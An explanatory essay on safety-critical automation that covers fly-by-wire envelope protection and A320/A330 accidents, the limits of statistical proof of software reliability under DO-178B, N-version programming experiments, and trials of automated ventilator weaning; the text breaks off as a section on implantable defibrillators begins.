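Airbus and Boeing disagreed most about what should happen when a pilot commands a manoeuvre beyond the software's safety limits. Airbus (2005) states that with the stick on its stops, the aircraft flies at the maximum safe limit. In normal law the pilot cannot exceed that limit. Bartley calls this "envelope limiting" and contrasts it with Boeing's "envelope protection", which discourages the pilot without preventing the manoeuvre. If a 777 pilot rolls too steeply, a motor pushes back against the wheel, but the pilot can overcome it by pushing harder. The column also becomes much heavier as the aircraft approaches a stall or flies too fast.

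The case for hard limits is strongest when a pilot has to react at once, for example to avoid a mountain or another aircraft. Few airline pilots have flown at 2.5 g, and without a limit they have to approach it cautiously in case they lose control or break the aircraft. An A320 pilot can pull the stick fully back immediately. In January 2009 a US Airways A320 lost both engines to a bird strike and came down on the Hudson River. In the last 150 feet it flew slowly enough to activate the angle-of-attack protection. The NTSB found that the captain could hold the stick fully back without risking a stall. The protection also kept the aircraft below the highest angle of attack that normal law allows, although the board considered that it gave the maximum performance available at the time.

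The best argument for Boeing's approach is an emergency that the designers did not foresee, when damaging the aircraft may be better than crashing it. In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747SP lost power in one engine over the Pacific, rolled over and fell into a near-vertical dive. The captain recovered with about 10,000 feet left by pulling an estimated 5.5 g, more than twice the design limit. The manoeuvre damaged the tail, but the aircraft landed. A 2.5 g limit would have made the recovery much longer, because at constant speed, pulling out of a vertical dive at 2.5 g takes about two and a half times as much height as at 5.5 g.

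Airbus replied that an A320 would never have entered the dive, because its software would have kept it level despite the failed engine. This is plausible while normal law is working. However, hard limits depend on accurate sensor data, and in 2008 false data caused an A330's computers to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing's soft limits also depend on sensors, but a pilot who recognises a false limit can overpower it. Soft limits give less protection when a frightened pilot wrongly overrides a correct one.

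Airbus's designers thus set limits in advance on what the pilot can demand, while Boeing's let the pilot make the final decision in an emergency. Neither emergency proves which choice is safer, because nobody can know how the other design would have performed. The two designs also differ less in practice than in the slogans, because both aircraft lose protections after serious failures.

### Habsheim, June 1988

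On 26 June 1988 an Air France A320, delivered three days earlier, made a low pass with 136 people on board at an air show in Habsheim, eastern France. Captain Michel Asseline planned to fly level at 100 feet, with the wheels down and the aircraft as slow as the software allowed. To do this he disabled alpha floor, a function that would otherwise have applied full thrust, and left the first officer to adjust the engines by hand. The manoeuvre was meant to demonstrate that the computers would prevent a stall.

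Neither pilot knew the airfield, and their map did not show the forest beyond it. They expected to fly along a paved runway, but on approach they saw the crowd beside a grass strip and turned towards it late. With the engines at idle, the aircraft sank through 100 feet and levelled off at about 30. Its speed fell to 122 knots and its nose rose to 15 degrees before the crew applied full power. About four seconds later, the aircraft hit the treetops. Everyone survived the impact, but three passengers died in the fire: a disabled boy, a girl trapped in her seat, and a woman who turned back to help her.

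French investigators found no fault in the aircraft and attributed the accident to the very low height, the low and falling speed, the idling engines and the late application of power. Jet engines need time to accelerate, and five seconds after the crew called for full thrust, the engine fans had reached about 83% of their rated speed, as the certification data predicted. Asseline also pulled back on the stick, but the angle-of-attack protection kept the elevators from raising the nose further. The software prevented a stall, as Airbus had promised, but the aircraft lacked the speed and thrust to climb.

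Asseline disputed these findings. He said that he had called for thrust earlier than the flight recorder showed and that the engines had not responded. His supporters claimed that about four seconds were missing from the recording, and a Swiss forensic institute suggested that someone had exchanged the recorders. Airbus replied in 1991 that an investigator on Asseline's side had misread a signal marking radio transmissions and so misaligned the recordings. The engine noise on the cockpit tape matched the engine speeds in the flight data, which supports the investigators' timeline. This match does not by itself disprove the claim that someone exchanged the recorders, but that claim does not establish a computer fault.

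In 1997 a French court convicted both pilots, two Air France officials and the president of the flying club of involuntary manslaughter. Asseline appealed, and the following year his prison sentence rose from six months to ten. No one from Airbus was a defendant. The criticism of the design that survives the official findings is that pilots could trust it too much. Pilots would not normally fly so close to a stall near the ground with idling engines, but this crew did because they trusted the protection, much as the operator at Tyler had trusted the Therac-25's safety mechanisms.

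### Warsaw, September 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw, hit an embankment and burned. A passenger and the training captain in the right-hand seat died. The pilots had tried to brake as soon as they felt the wheels touch, but the aircraft's logic blocked its main braking devices for nine seconds.

Thrust reversers and spoilers can cause a crash if they open in flight, so Airbus fitted an interlock that required evidence of a landing:

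- The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway, required compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gears, or wheel speeds above 72 knots on both.
- The thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards, required compressed shock absorbers on both main gears.
- The wheel brakes required the wheels on both sides to be turning at more than 80% of a calculated reference speed.

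The crew had heard reports of windshear, a sudden change in wind, and had added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The pilot expected a crosswind from the right and landed with the right wing low. By then the wind had shifted to a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, which increased the plane's speed over the ground.

| Seconds after first contact | Event | Distance along runway | Ground speed |
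|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right main wheels touch | 770 m | 170 knots |
| 3 | Nose wheel touches | 1,028 m | 164 knots |
| 4 | Reverser levers at full, with no effect | 1,113 m | 164 knots |
| 9 | Left main gear compresses and the logic unlocks | 1,525 m | 154 knots |
| 11 | Spoilers fully extended | 1,680 m | 148 knots |
| 13 | Wheel brakes take effect | 1,830 m | 136 knots |
| 14 | Full reverse thrust | 1,900 m | 132 knots |
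| 31 | Aircraft leaves the runway | 2,800 m | 72 knots |

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, explains why the logic took so long to unlock. He had been responsible for the A320's landing gear at British Aerospace, according to the University of Bielefeld, which published his analysis. The aircraft weighed about 59 tonnes, but at an airspeed of 152 knots its wings still carried 51.5 tonnes, leaving just over 7 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both shock absorbers took about 12.6 tonnes, or 6.3 each, and the load on the wheels did not reach that total until the airspeed had fallen to about 143 knots. Even a level landing would have delayed braking by about four seconds, and the lowered right wing added to the delay. The wheel-speed condition did not help, because the tyres were sliding on a film of water instead of spinning up.

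The spoilers would have pressed the wheels onto the runway, but the interlock kept the spoilers closed until the wheels were already pressed down. The pilots could not override the interlock.

Leyman then calculated how far the aircraft would have travelled before stopping under different conditions, taking the runway as 2,830 metres long.

| Condition changed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 m |
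| Braking starts once one main gear and the nose gear are down | 2,745 m |
| No aquaplaning, and so no delay in braking | about 2,350 m |
| Airspeed and tailwind at Lufthansa's limits | 2,225 m |

Any one of these changes would have kept the aircraft on the runway, although changing the logic would have left only 85 metres to spare. Leyman's discussion gives a more comfortable figure of 2,510 metres for that change, but his table shows that this figure also assumes no aquaplaning. All the distances depend partly on his estimates of the aircraft's performance, but his model places the aircraft within two metres of its actual position when it had slowed to 70 knots.

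The Polish investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause and said that the design of the braking logic had also affected what the crew could do. Leyman thought it pointless to single out one cause. He criticised both the braking logic and the crew's decision to continue landing so fast with such a tailwind. The logic would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa allowed an increase of 20 knots, which left a margin of only 3, while Airbus's manual allowed 15. The investigators also noted an embankment 90 metres beyond the runway, which was missing from the published airport information, but they left it out of their statement of the cause.

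The Warsaw accident fits Leveson's argument that most software-related accidents come from flawed requirements. The A320's interlock worked as specified, but it kept the brakes from engaging when the aircraft was already on the ground. The Therac-25 had a different problem, as it lacked an interlock that would have stopped a dangerous beam. Extra computers would not have helped the A320, because each would have applied the same definition of a landing. Leyman understood from informal contacts that Lufthansa responded by advising crews to use less flap in extreme weather. Airbus changed the logic to reduce some of the lift immediately on touchdown, while leaving enough for the pilots to abandon the landing and climb away.

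## How much proof of software safety is possible

Regulators required manufacturers to show that any failure capable of destroying an airliner would occur less than once in a billion flight hours. FAA guidance left software faults out of this calculation, so the certification rules allowed Airbus to omit programming errors from its calculations for the A320.

### The billion-hour target

Regulators derived the number from accident history. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant a rate of at most 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour for all systems together. They then made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a catastrophe, and divided the total among them, which gave a limit of 10<sup>-9</sup>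 per hour for each.

No single aircraft will fly anywhere near a billion hours, but a whole fleet accumulates hours quickly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. At a failure rate of 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour, the probability of at least one such failure in a given critical system across the fleet is about 0.1. Since an aircraft has many critical systems, they considered the requirement reasonable.

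### DO-178B and the grading of process

For software, regulators relied on DO-178B, a standard that the American industry body RTCA published in December 1992. It contains no failure rates. The developer works out the worst harm that a software failure could cause, which determines the design assurance level. The developer then has to meet the objectives set for that level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must cover |
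|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prevents safe flight and landing | 66 | Every condition, shown to affect the decision on its own |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 65 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Heavier crew workload, possible injuries | 57 | Every program statement |
| D | Slight inconvenience or extra work | 28 | No set coverage of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Most of the objectives concern records and checks. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that exercise it. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do more of the checking.

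The A320's rule for releasing the ground spoilers shows what Level A testing involves. The rule required either that the left and right landing gear both be compressed or that the left and right wheels both be turning fast enough. These four conditions can combine in 16 ways, but five well-chosen tests are enough to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The program would pass all five even though this rule delayed braking at Warsaw, because the tests compare the program with its requirement, and the fault was in the requirement.

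DO-178C replaced DO-178B in 2011, keeping the same five levels and adding supplements on techniques such as formal proof. Both versions depend on developers being able to trace code to written requirements. Developers cannot do this for behaviour a program has learned from data, so aviation regulators are working on separate "learning assurance" for such components.

The standard's drafters considered setting limits on the probability of software errors, but concluded that available methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the necessary level. Littlewood and Strigini objected that if regulators treat every other risk numerically, they cannot reasonably exempt software. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, conceding that the authority could not fully verify the A320's software.

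Flight control has a required failure limit of 10<sup>-9</sup>, but nobody measures whether the software meets it. Later writers sometimes overlook this. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), for example, cites the limit as proof that regulators of AI could set measurable failure limits. The standard also does not establish that Level A software fails a hundred times less often than Level B software, although their targets, 10<sup>-9</sup> and 10<sup>-7</sup>, differ by that factor.

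### Why testing falls short

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e<sup>−λt</sup>. To be 99% confident that the rate is below 10<sup>-9</sup>, engineers need a test so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 1% chance of passing. They therefore solve

e<sup>−λt</sup> = 0.01, with λ = 10<sup>-9</sup>,

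which gives t = ln(100) / 10<sup>-9</sup>, or about 4.6 billion hours. One aircraft would need 525,000 years, and 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 525 years. If the system failed once during the test, the total would rise to about 6.6 billion hours.

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, reached the same conclusion in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a stricter target, a failure probability of 10<sup>-9</sup> for a whole ten-hour flight, and calculated the average wait for the first failure during testing. With ten copies on test, the wait was about 114,000 years. With 10,000 copies it was still 114 years, and they thought budgets for such systems rarely allowed more than ten copies.

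Engineers can also extrapolate from the bugs they have already removed. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet their target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

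These calculations apply to software that runs continuously. A flight control computer handles ten or more sets of inputs every second, whereas the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor may have to act only once in several years. British nuclear guidelines of the time told assessors never to assume that such software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Showing that failure rate with 99% confidence would take about 46,000 realistic simulated demands without a failure, which is a feasible number of tests. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

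### What a clean record is worth

A regulator might not need 99% confidence, so Littlewood and Strigini also asked how far failure-free operation should change a person's beliefs. They used Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and updates it with new evidence.

The simplest version starts with an observer who considers every possible failure rate equally likely. After t<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, high rates become less credible, in proportion to e<sup>−λt<sub>0</sub></sup>. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over all the rates, weighted in this way, gives

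P(no failure in the next t hours) = t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t).

If a program has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same length of time again without failing is one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, it therefore has even odds of running for another 1,000, and about a 1% chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even odds of running for a billion hours would require observing that many hours without failure first.

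Statisticians disagree about how to represent ignorance, and another common choice raises the even odds to 71%, but a feasible test still falls short of the target by a factor of many thousands. Confidence can come instead from the observer's prior beliefs, but then the test adds little. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants even odds that the software will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand, has to more or less believe in those odds from the outset.

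They applied similar reasoning to standards that certify a development process. If the process has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, an observer who started with no knowledge of its success rate should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. Success means that the software met the target, which nobody can know until it has been in service for a very long time.

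### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

If engineers cannot test one program enough, they might combine several. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, three that each fail once in a million runs would produce a wrong majority only about three times in a trillion.

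In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 versions of a simplified anti-missile program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each so that testing would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and checked the 241 results each version produced per case against those of a carefully checked reference program.

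Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, including two cases in which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 127 shared failures, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code. Knight and Leveson calculated that the observed number was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, and rejected the assumption of independence.

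Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but gives wrong answers when the computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The experimenters thought none of the shared faults came from the specification.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that if some inputs are harder than others, programs will fail on the same inputs even when their programmers share no mistakes. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each of two programs has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the others. Each program then fails once in 10,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 100 million inputs, but they do so once in 100,000. That is 1,000 times as often as independence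 would imply, though still only a tenth as often as one program fails.

The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the students had under a year of experience outside their degree courses. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the result might not extend to other applications, and did not conclude that N-version programming was useless. Its supporters attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

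Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) replicated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI coding agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to agents from five systems and kept the 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, against 115 expected. Shape of Code counts the shared failures separately for the programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, and finds 424 to 426 in each. If both sets of figures are right, programs in all three languages failed on nearly all the same inputs, so changing the language made little difference. Unlike Knight and Leveson, Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification.

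Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs. The average fell from 387 failures for a single program to 131 for a group, and about two-thirds of the groups never failed. This supports Airbus's decision to use two different computer designs. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, also reports clear evidence of some gain over a single version. But none of these results lets a manufacturer multiply the programs' failure probabilities together, which assumes that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

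### Other kinds of evidence

Formal proof is an alternative to statistical evidence. Engineers write the specification in mathematical form and prove that the program satisfies it for every possible input. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that proofs can contain mistakes, which better tools might reduce, and that a proof applies to a mathematical description of the aircraft and its surroundings, which may be wrong. They thought proof might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of none that yet qualified.

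Tools have improved since then. In 2003 a French analysis program called Astrée proved that the A340's primary flight control software contained no run-time errors, such as division by zero. This was a substantial result for a large industrial program, but it did not show that the control laws were correct.

Fleet experience can supply far more hours than testing. About 11,300 A320-family aircraft are in service, and if each flies 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flies about 34 million. Even at that rate, the fleet would need about 135 years without a catastrophic software failure to reach 4.6 billion hours. Those hours also count fully only if the software stays the same. A correction can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that only another long period without failures can show that it has not.

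Engineers usually have several kinds of evidence at once. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a good development record followed by long failure-free operation justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby later developed a more promising approach, based on the chance that a program contains no dangerous faults. Such a program will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. If a regulator is 90% sure that a program has no dangerous faults, the chance of a dangerous failure over the fleet's whole life is at most 10%, about what the 10<sup>-9</sup> target allows for one system. DO-178B makes more sense under this approach, because traced requirements and independent checks are evidence about faults, even though they don't provide a failure rate. The hard part is then justifying the 90%, which still depends on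 judgement.

The remaining option is to rely less on the software. A designer can add a simple, separate safety mechanism, as nuclear plants do, so that a software failure alone does not cause a catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini also note that how dependable a computer must be depends on what it replaces. Surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients, but a new flight control computer has to match a safety record that is already extremely good.

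### Accident rates by aircraft generation

Airbus sorts jet airliners into four generations. The first covers the early jets, the second has better autopilots, the third adds electronic displays and flight management systems, and the fourth has fly-by-wire with envelope protection. In Airbus's published statistics, the rate of fatal accidents per flight falls with each generation. The company credits envelope protection with much of the fall from the third generation to the fourth, because fewer aircraft now crash after their pilots lose control.

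Over the same decades, airliners also gained systems that warn of high ground, and pilot training, weather forecasting and air traffic control improved. New aircraft also tend to go first to wealthy airlines with good maintenance. Comparing aircraft generations in the same years removes some of these effects, but not the differences between airlines. A closer comparison is between the fly-by-wire A320 family and the Boeing 737 Next Generation, which entered service in the late 1990s with mechanical controls and flies similar routes. Their fatal accident rates have been close. This suggests that fly-by-wire airliners can be very safe, but gives little support to the idea that fly-by-wire accounts for most of the improvement in safety.

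Accident rates are also too coarse to show whether software meets the target. The National Academies cite a 2022 fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights, or about 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour if a flight lasts two hours. Software that failed catastrophically at ten times the permitted rate would add only a fifth to this risk, and yearly fluctuations could easily hide the increase.

Levy and Perl report a stronger-sounding fact, that investigators have attributed no commercial airliner crash to a failure in software certified under DO-178. This is true only if "failure" means that the software did not do what its requirements specified. The claim leaves out crashes like those of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, in which software followed a dangerous specification, and serious upsets that killed nobody.

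### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas A330 with 315 people on board was cruising at 37,000 feet near Western Australia when it twice pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. People who were not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew landed at a nearby air base.

One of the aircraft's three sensor units had begun sending brief false values, or spikes. Some indicated an angle of attack high enough to stall the aircraft. The designers had foreseen isolated spikes, so when the flight control computers detected one, they ignored the new data and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present when that period ended, they treated it as a valid reading. The envelope protection then pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening.

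The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours of A330s and the related A340s. It never established what had triggered the fault in the unit. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only even odds that 28 million hours without a failure will be followed by another 28 million, so a failure after such a record is not very surprising. As at Warsaw, extra computers would not have helped. A proof that the program matched its specification would not have exposed the flaw either, because the rule was part of the design. Airbus rewrote the rule after the accident.

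### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down, and the crew diverted to Tampa. US investigators found that the aircraft lost about 100 feet and that 22 people were injured, according to FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding*.

Airbus located the malfunction in one of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers. Each A320 has two, made by Thales, formerly Thomson-CSF. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls needed. A high-energy particle can corrupt data by changing a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. On 28 November Airbus told airlines to correct the problem before each affected aircraft's next passenger flight. The order covered about 6,000 aircraft, more than half the fleet, according to SDNA's *«Σταματήστε αμέσως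 τις πτήσεις»*, a Greek news report that drew on Reuters.

For about two-thirds of the aircraft, the repair was to reload an earlier version of the software, which took around two hours. Hundreds of others potentially needed new hardware. Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*, another Greek report, adds that Thales said the computer met Airbus's specification and that Thales was not responsible for the software at issue.

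The Therac-25's fault tree included random disturbances, such as those from radiation, but left out programming errors. In the A320, the two kinds of fault seem to have been connected. Returning to the old software was an acceptable repair, so the new version had presumably made the computer more vulnerable to radiation. More than three decades of A320 flying were therefore weak evidence about the safety of the version on board in October 2025.

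By 1 December, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the change. The industry had repaired most of a worldwide fleet about a month after a single nonfatal upset. With the Therac-25, two years passed between the first known overdose and the final correction plan for eleven machines.

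## Machines that adjust treatment themselves, 1990–2016

Airbus could test its control laws in simulators because engineers understand the physics of flight well. Designers of automatic medical treatment had no comparable model of a critically ill patient, whose lungs and muscles can change within hours. Most early attempts to automate a ventilator held one measurement, such as the carbon dioxide in exhaled breath, at a set value. Von Platen and colleagues listed 18 systems that did this for carbon dioxide or blood acidity between 1957 and 2004, and found that none had gone beyond proof of concept.

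A group at the Henri Mondor Hospital in Créteil, near Paris, built a system that imitated doctors instead of modelling the lungs. *A knowledge-based system for assisted ventilation of patients in intensive care units* (Dojat, Brochard and colleagues, 1992) described GANESH, an expert system that ran on a bedside personal computer and applied the rules of the hospital's specialists. Unlike earlier expert systems for ventilation, which only gave advice, GANESH changed the ventilator's settings itself, but only for weaning, the gradual withdrawal of breathing support from a recovering patient.

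Weaning takes up about 40% of the time patients spend on ventilators, according to *Wean Earlier and Automatically with New technology (the WEAN study)* (Burns, Meade and colleagues, 2009). Delaying it exposes the patient to pneumonia and weakens the breathing muscles. If staff remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back.

### The zone of comfort

GANESH worked in a mode called pressure support, in which the patient starts each breath and the ventilator adds a set pressure until the patient breathes out. Doctors measure this pressure in centimetres of water. The machine does nearly all the work of breathing at a high setting, and the patient takes over most of it as the pressure falls.

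The program used three measurements to choose the pressure. A patient was in the "zone of respiratory comfort" when all three were within these limits:

- between 12 and 28 breaths a minute
- more than 300 millilitres per breath, or 250 for patients under 55 kilograms
- carbon dioxide at the end of each breath below 55 millimetres of mercury, or 65 for patients with chronic obstructive lung disease

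The breathing rate was the most informative of the three, because overloaded muscles soon produce fast, shallow breaths.

GANESH had 142 rules. Suppose that a 70-kilogram patient with a breathing tube is receiving 12 cm of support and was comfortable at the last check. One cycle could then run as follows:

1. The computer takes a reading every ten seconds for several minutes and averages the results. The patient is taking 30 breaths a minute of 280 millilitres each.
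2. The volume is below 300 millilitres, so one rule classifies the ventilation as "insufficient".
3. The previous check was normal, so a second rule sets the patient's stability to "bad".
4. A third rule responds by raising the support by 4 cm, to 16, and schedules a new check in five minutes.
5. If the patient is comfortable again, the program waits before lowering the support. Between 15 and 20 cm, the wait is 240 minutes.

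Once the support was down to 9 cm, GANESH kept it there and checked the patient every two minutes. If the patient stayed comfortable for a preset period, the program reported that weaning was possible. Doctors then decided whether to disconnect the ventilator.

The designers also planned for computer failure. The ventilator's own alarms stayed on, and if the computer sent nothing for a minute, the ventilator returned to the settings on its front panel. If the patient stopped breathing and needed more ventilation, the program switched the ventilator to a mode that delivered every breath.

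In the first test, GANESH controlled the ventilation of 19 patients for up to about a day. Ten of them had passed standard tests of readiness for weaning, and they spent 95% of the time in the comfort zone. GANESH classified all ten as ready, and all ten then breathed unaided. The other nine spent 72% of the time in the zone, and one of them only 30%. The test had no comparison group, and the comfort zone was both the program's target and the measure of its success. The test showed that the program could follow its rules on real patients, but not that patients recovered sooner.

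### From NéoGanesh to SmartCare

The original software was hard to extend, so the group rebuilt it as NéoGanesh. Dojat, Pachet and colleagues (1997) explain in *NéoGanesh* that a ventilator already contained faster control loops. One adjusted the valves within about a millisecond, and another could change the support within a breath or two to hold a chosen volume or breathing rate. NéoGanesh added the slower decisions that doctors made over minutes and hours. It also handled time better than its predecessor, because it could ignore a brief disturbance between two similar stable periods and join them.

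Five patients spent 24 hours on NéoGanesh and 24 hours on ordinary care, in random order. They were in the comfort zone 91% of the time with the program and 71% without it, at nearly the same average support. In a separate study of 38 patients, 89% of those the program classified as ready to come off the ventilator could manage without it, against 77% of those the hospital's usual tests classified as ready. Both studies were small and took place at the hospital that had supplied the program's rules.

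NéoGanesh's designers deliberately left out much of what doctors consider, including heart failure, neurological problems and difficulty in getting oxygen into the blood, all of which can affect weaning. They argued that these limits made it possible to use a closed loop at the bedside.

The German manufacturer Dräger turned the system into a commercial product, SmartCare. This took more than a decade from conception to sale, according to *Development and implementation of explicit computerized protocols for mechanical ventilation in children* (Jouvet, Hernert and Wysocki, 2011). SmartCare kept the three measurements but changed the normal range for breathing rate to 15–30 a minute, or up to 34 for patients with neurological disease. Staff entered the patient's weight, relevant illnesses, and the types of breathing tube and humidifier. The program then averaged its readings every two to five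 minutes, sorted the result into one of eight diagnoses and adjusted the support.

When the support was low enough, SmartCare also tested whether the patient could do without it. It held the support at a minimum for 30 minutes to two hours and, if the patient remained comfortable, displayed a message that the patient was "ready for separation from ventilator". Staff still set the oxygen concentration and decided when to remove the tube. SmartCare therefore controlled breathing support in a closed loop but only advised staff on removing the tube, and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite contrary evidence, could still affect their decision.

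Jouvet and colleagues list three precautions common to such products. The program changes settings only within the alarm limits that staff have chosen, it stops automatic control when essential data are missing, and most developers start with weaning, when the patient is already recovering. Jouvet and colleagues also found that the products they reviewed did not report when staff rejected a recommendation in everyday use, so developers could not study those refusals to find bad rules.

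### What the ventilator trials compared

Lellouche, Mancebo and colleagues (2006), in *A multicenter randomized trial of computer-driven protocolized weaning from mechanical ventilation*, tested the system on 144 patients in five European intensive care units, randomly assigning each patient to computer-driven weaning or the unit's usual care. Computer-driven weaning shortened median weaning time by two days, from four to two in Burns and colleagues' summary. The median stay in intensive care fell from 15.5 days to 12. About a fifth of patients needed a breathing tube again, with no statistically significant difference between the groups.

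Dojat and Brochard, who had helped build GANESH, were among the investigators, and HospiMedica's *Computerized Weaning Reduces Ventilation Time* (2006) lists their hospital as one of the five. Their involvement is a reason to want independent confirmation, but the control group's treatment matters more. Most of the units had written weaning protocols, yet Lellouche and colleagues estimated that staff in the usual-care group followed the recommendation on breathing trials only 51% of the time.

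Two years later, Louise Rose and colleagues reported an independent trial of SmartCare with 102 patients in one Australian unit. The program did not shorten weaning: the median time to successful removal of the tube was 43 hours with it and 40 hours without it, according to *Monday August 4, 2008*, an intensive care blog's summary of the trial. The unit had no formal weaning protocol, but it had one nurse for each patient, and most of the nurses held a graduate qualification in critical care.

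SmartCare may have helped mainly by checking patients often, which would explain why the results differed. If staff test a patient every morning, someone who becomes ready an hour after the test waits another 23 hours. A program that checks every few minutes, day and night, can remove most of that delay. A skilled nurse who is always at the bedside can remove it too, leaving little for the program to improve. A written protocol helps only if someone has time to carry it out. This explanation fits both trials, but the hospitals and patients also differed, so the trials do not prove that staffing caused the difference.

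*Smart Care™ versus respiratory physiotherapy–driven manual weaning for critically ill adult patients* (Taniguchi, Victor and colleagues, 2015) compared SmartCare with weaning by respiratory physiotherapists, an unusually active form of human care. At a hospital in São Paulo, 35 patients were assigned to SmartCare and 35 to physiotherapists who followed an established protocol. The physiotherapists weaned their patients in a median of 60 minutes, against 110 for SmartCare. They removed the tube at a median pressure support of 8 cm of water, whereas SmartCare first lowered it to 5. Two patients in each group needed the tube again.

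Taniguchi and colleagues credit the physiotherapists' ability to deal with individual difficulties. But six SmartCare patients had complications unrelated to the ventilator, such as bleeding or nausea, against two in the other group, and some of these complications delayed the tube's removal. The time saved was also small in practice, since total time on the ventilator was similar in the two groups, at around four days. Every patient had already recovered enough to attempt weaning when the trial began, so it could not show whether a program would have detected the recovery sooner.

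Burns and colleagues designed their WEAN study to start earlier and gave the control group its own detailed protocol. The eight participating Canadian units used the same sedation rules for both groups, because drowsy patients take longer to wean. In results published in 2013, SmartCare patients came off the ventilator for good after a median of four days, compared with five for the protocol group. So the program could still save time compared with a protocol, but less than in the 2006 trial.

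In a meta-analysis of seven trials with 496 patients, cited by Taniguchi and colleagues, SmartCare shortened weaning by an average of 2.7 days, but the trials varied widely. *SmartCare™ versus non‐automated weaning strategies for weaning time*, a systematic review of ten small trials, reached a similarly favourable conclusion but rated the evidence as low to moderate in quality. The average is of limited use to a hospital deciding whether to buy the machine, because the gain might range from days in a unit that rarely tests its patients to nothing in one with a specialist nurse at every bed.

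### How an implanted defibrillator decides

An implantable defibrillator is a battery-powered device under the skin with a wire leading into the heart. It has to recognise a fatal rhythm and stop it within seconds, whereas a ventilator program can wait several minutes before changing a setting. Surgeons first implanted a defibrillator in a patient in 1980. The device acts without anyone's approval, and the patient may be unconscious by the time it does.

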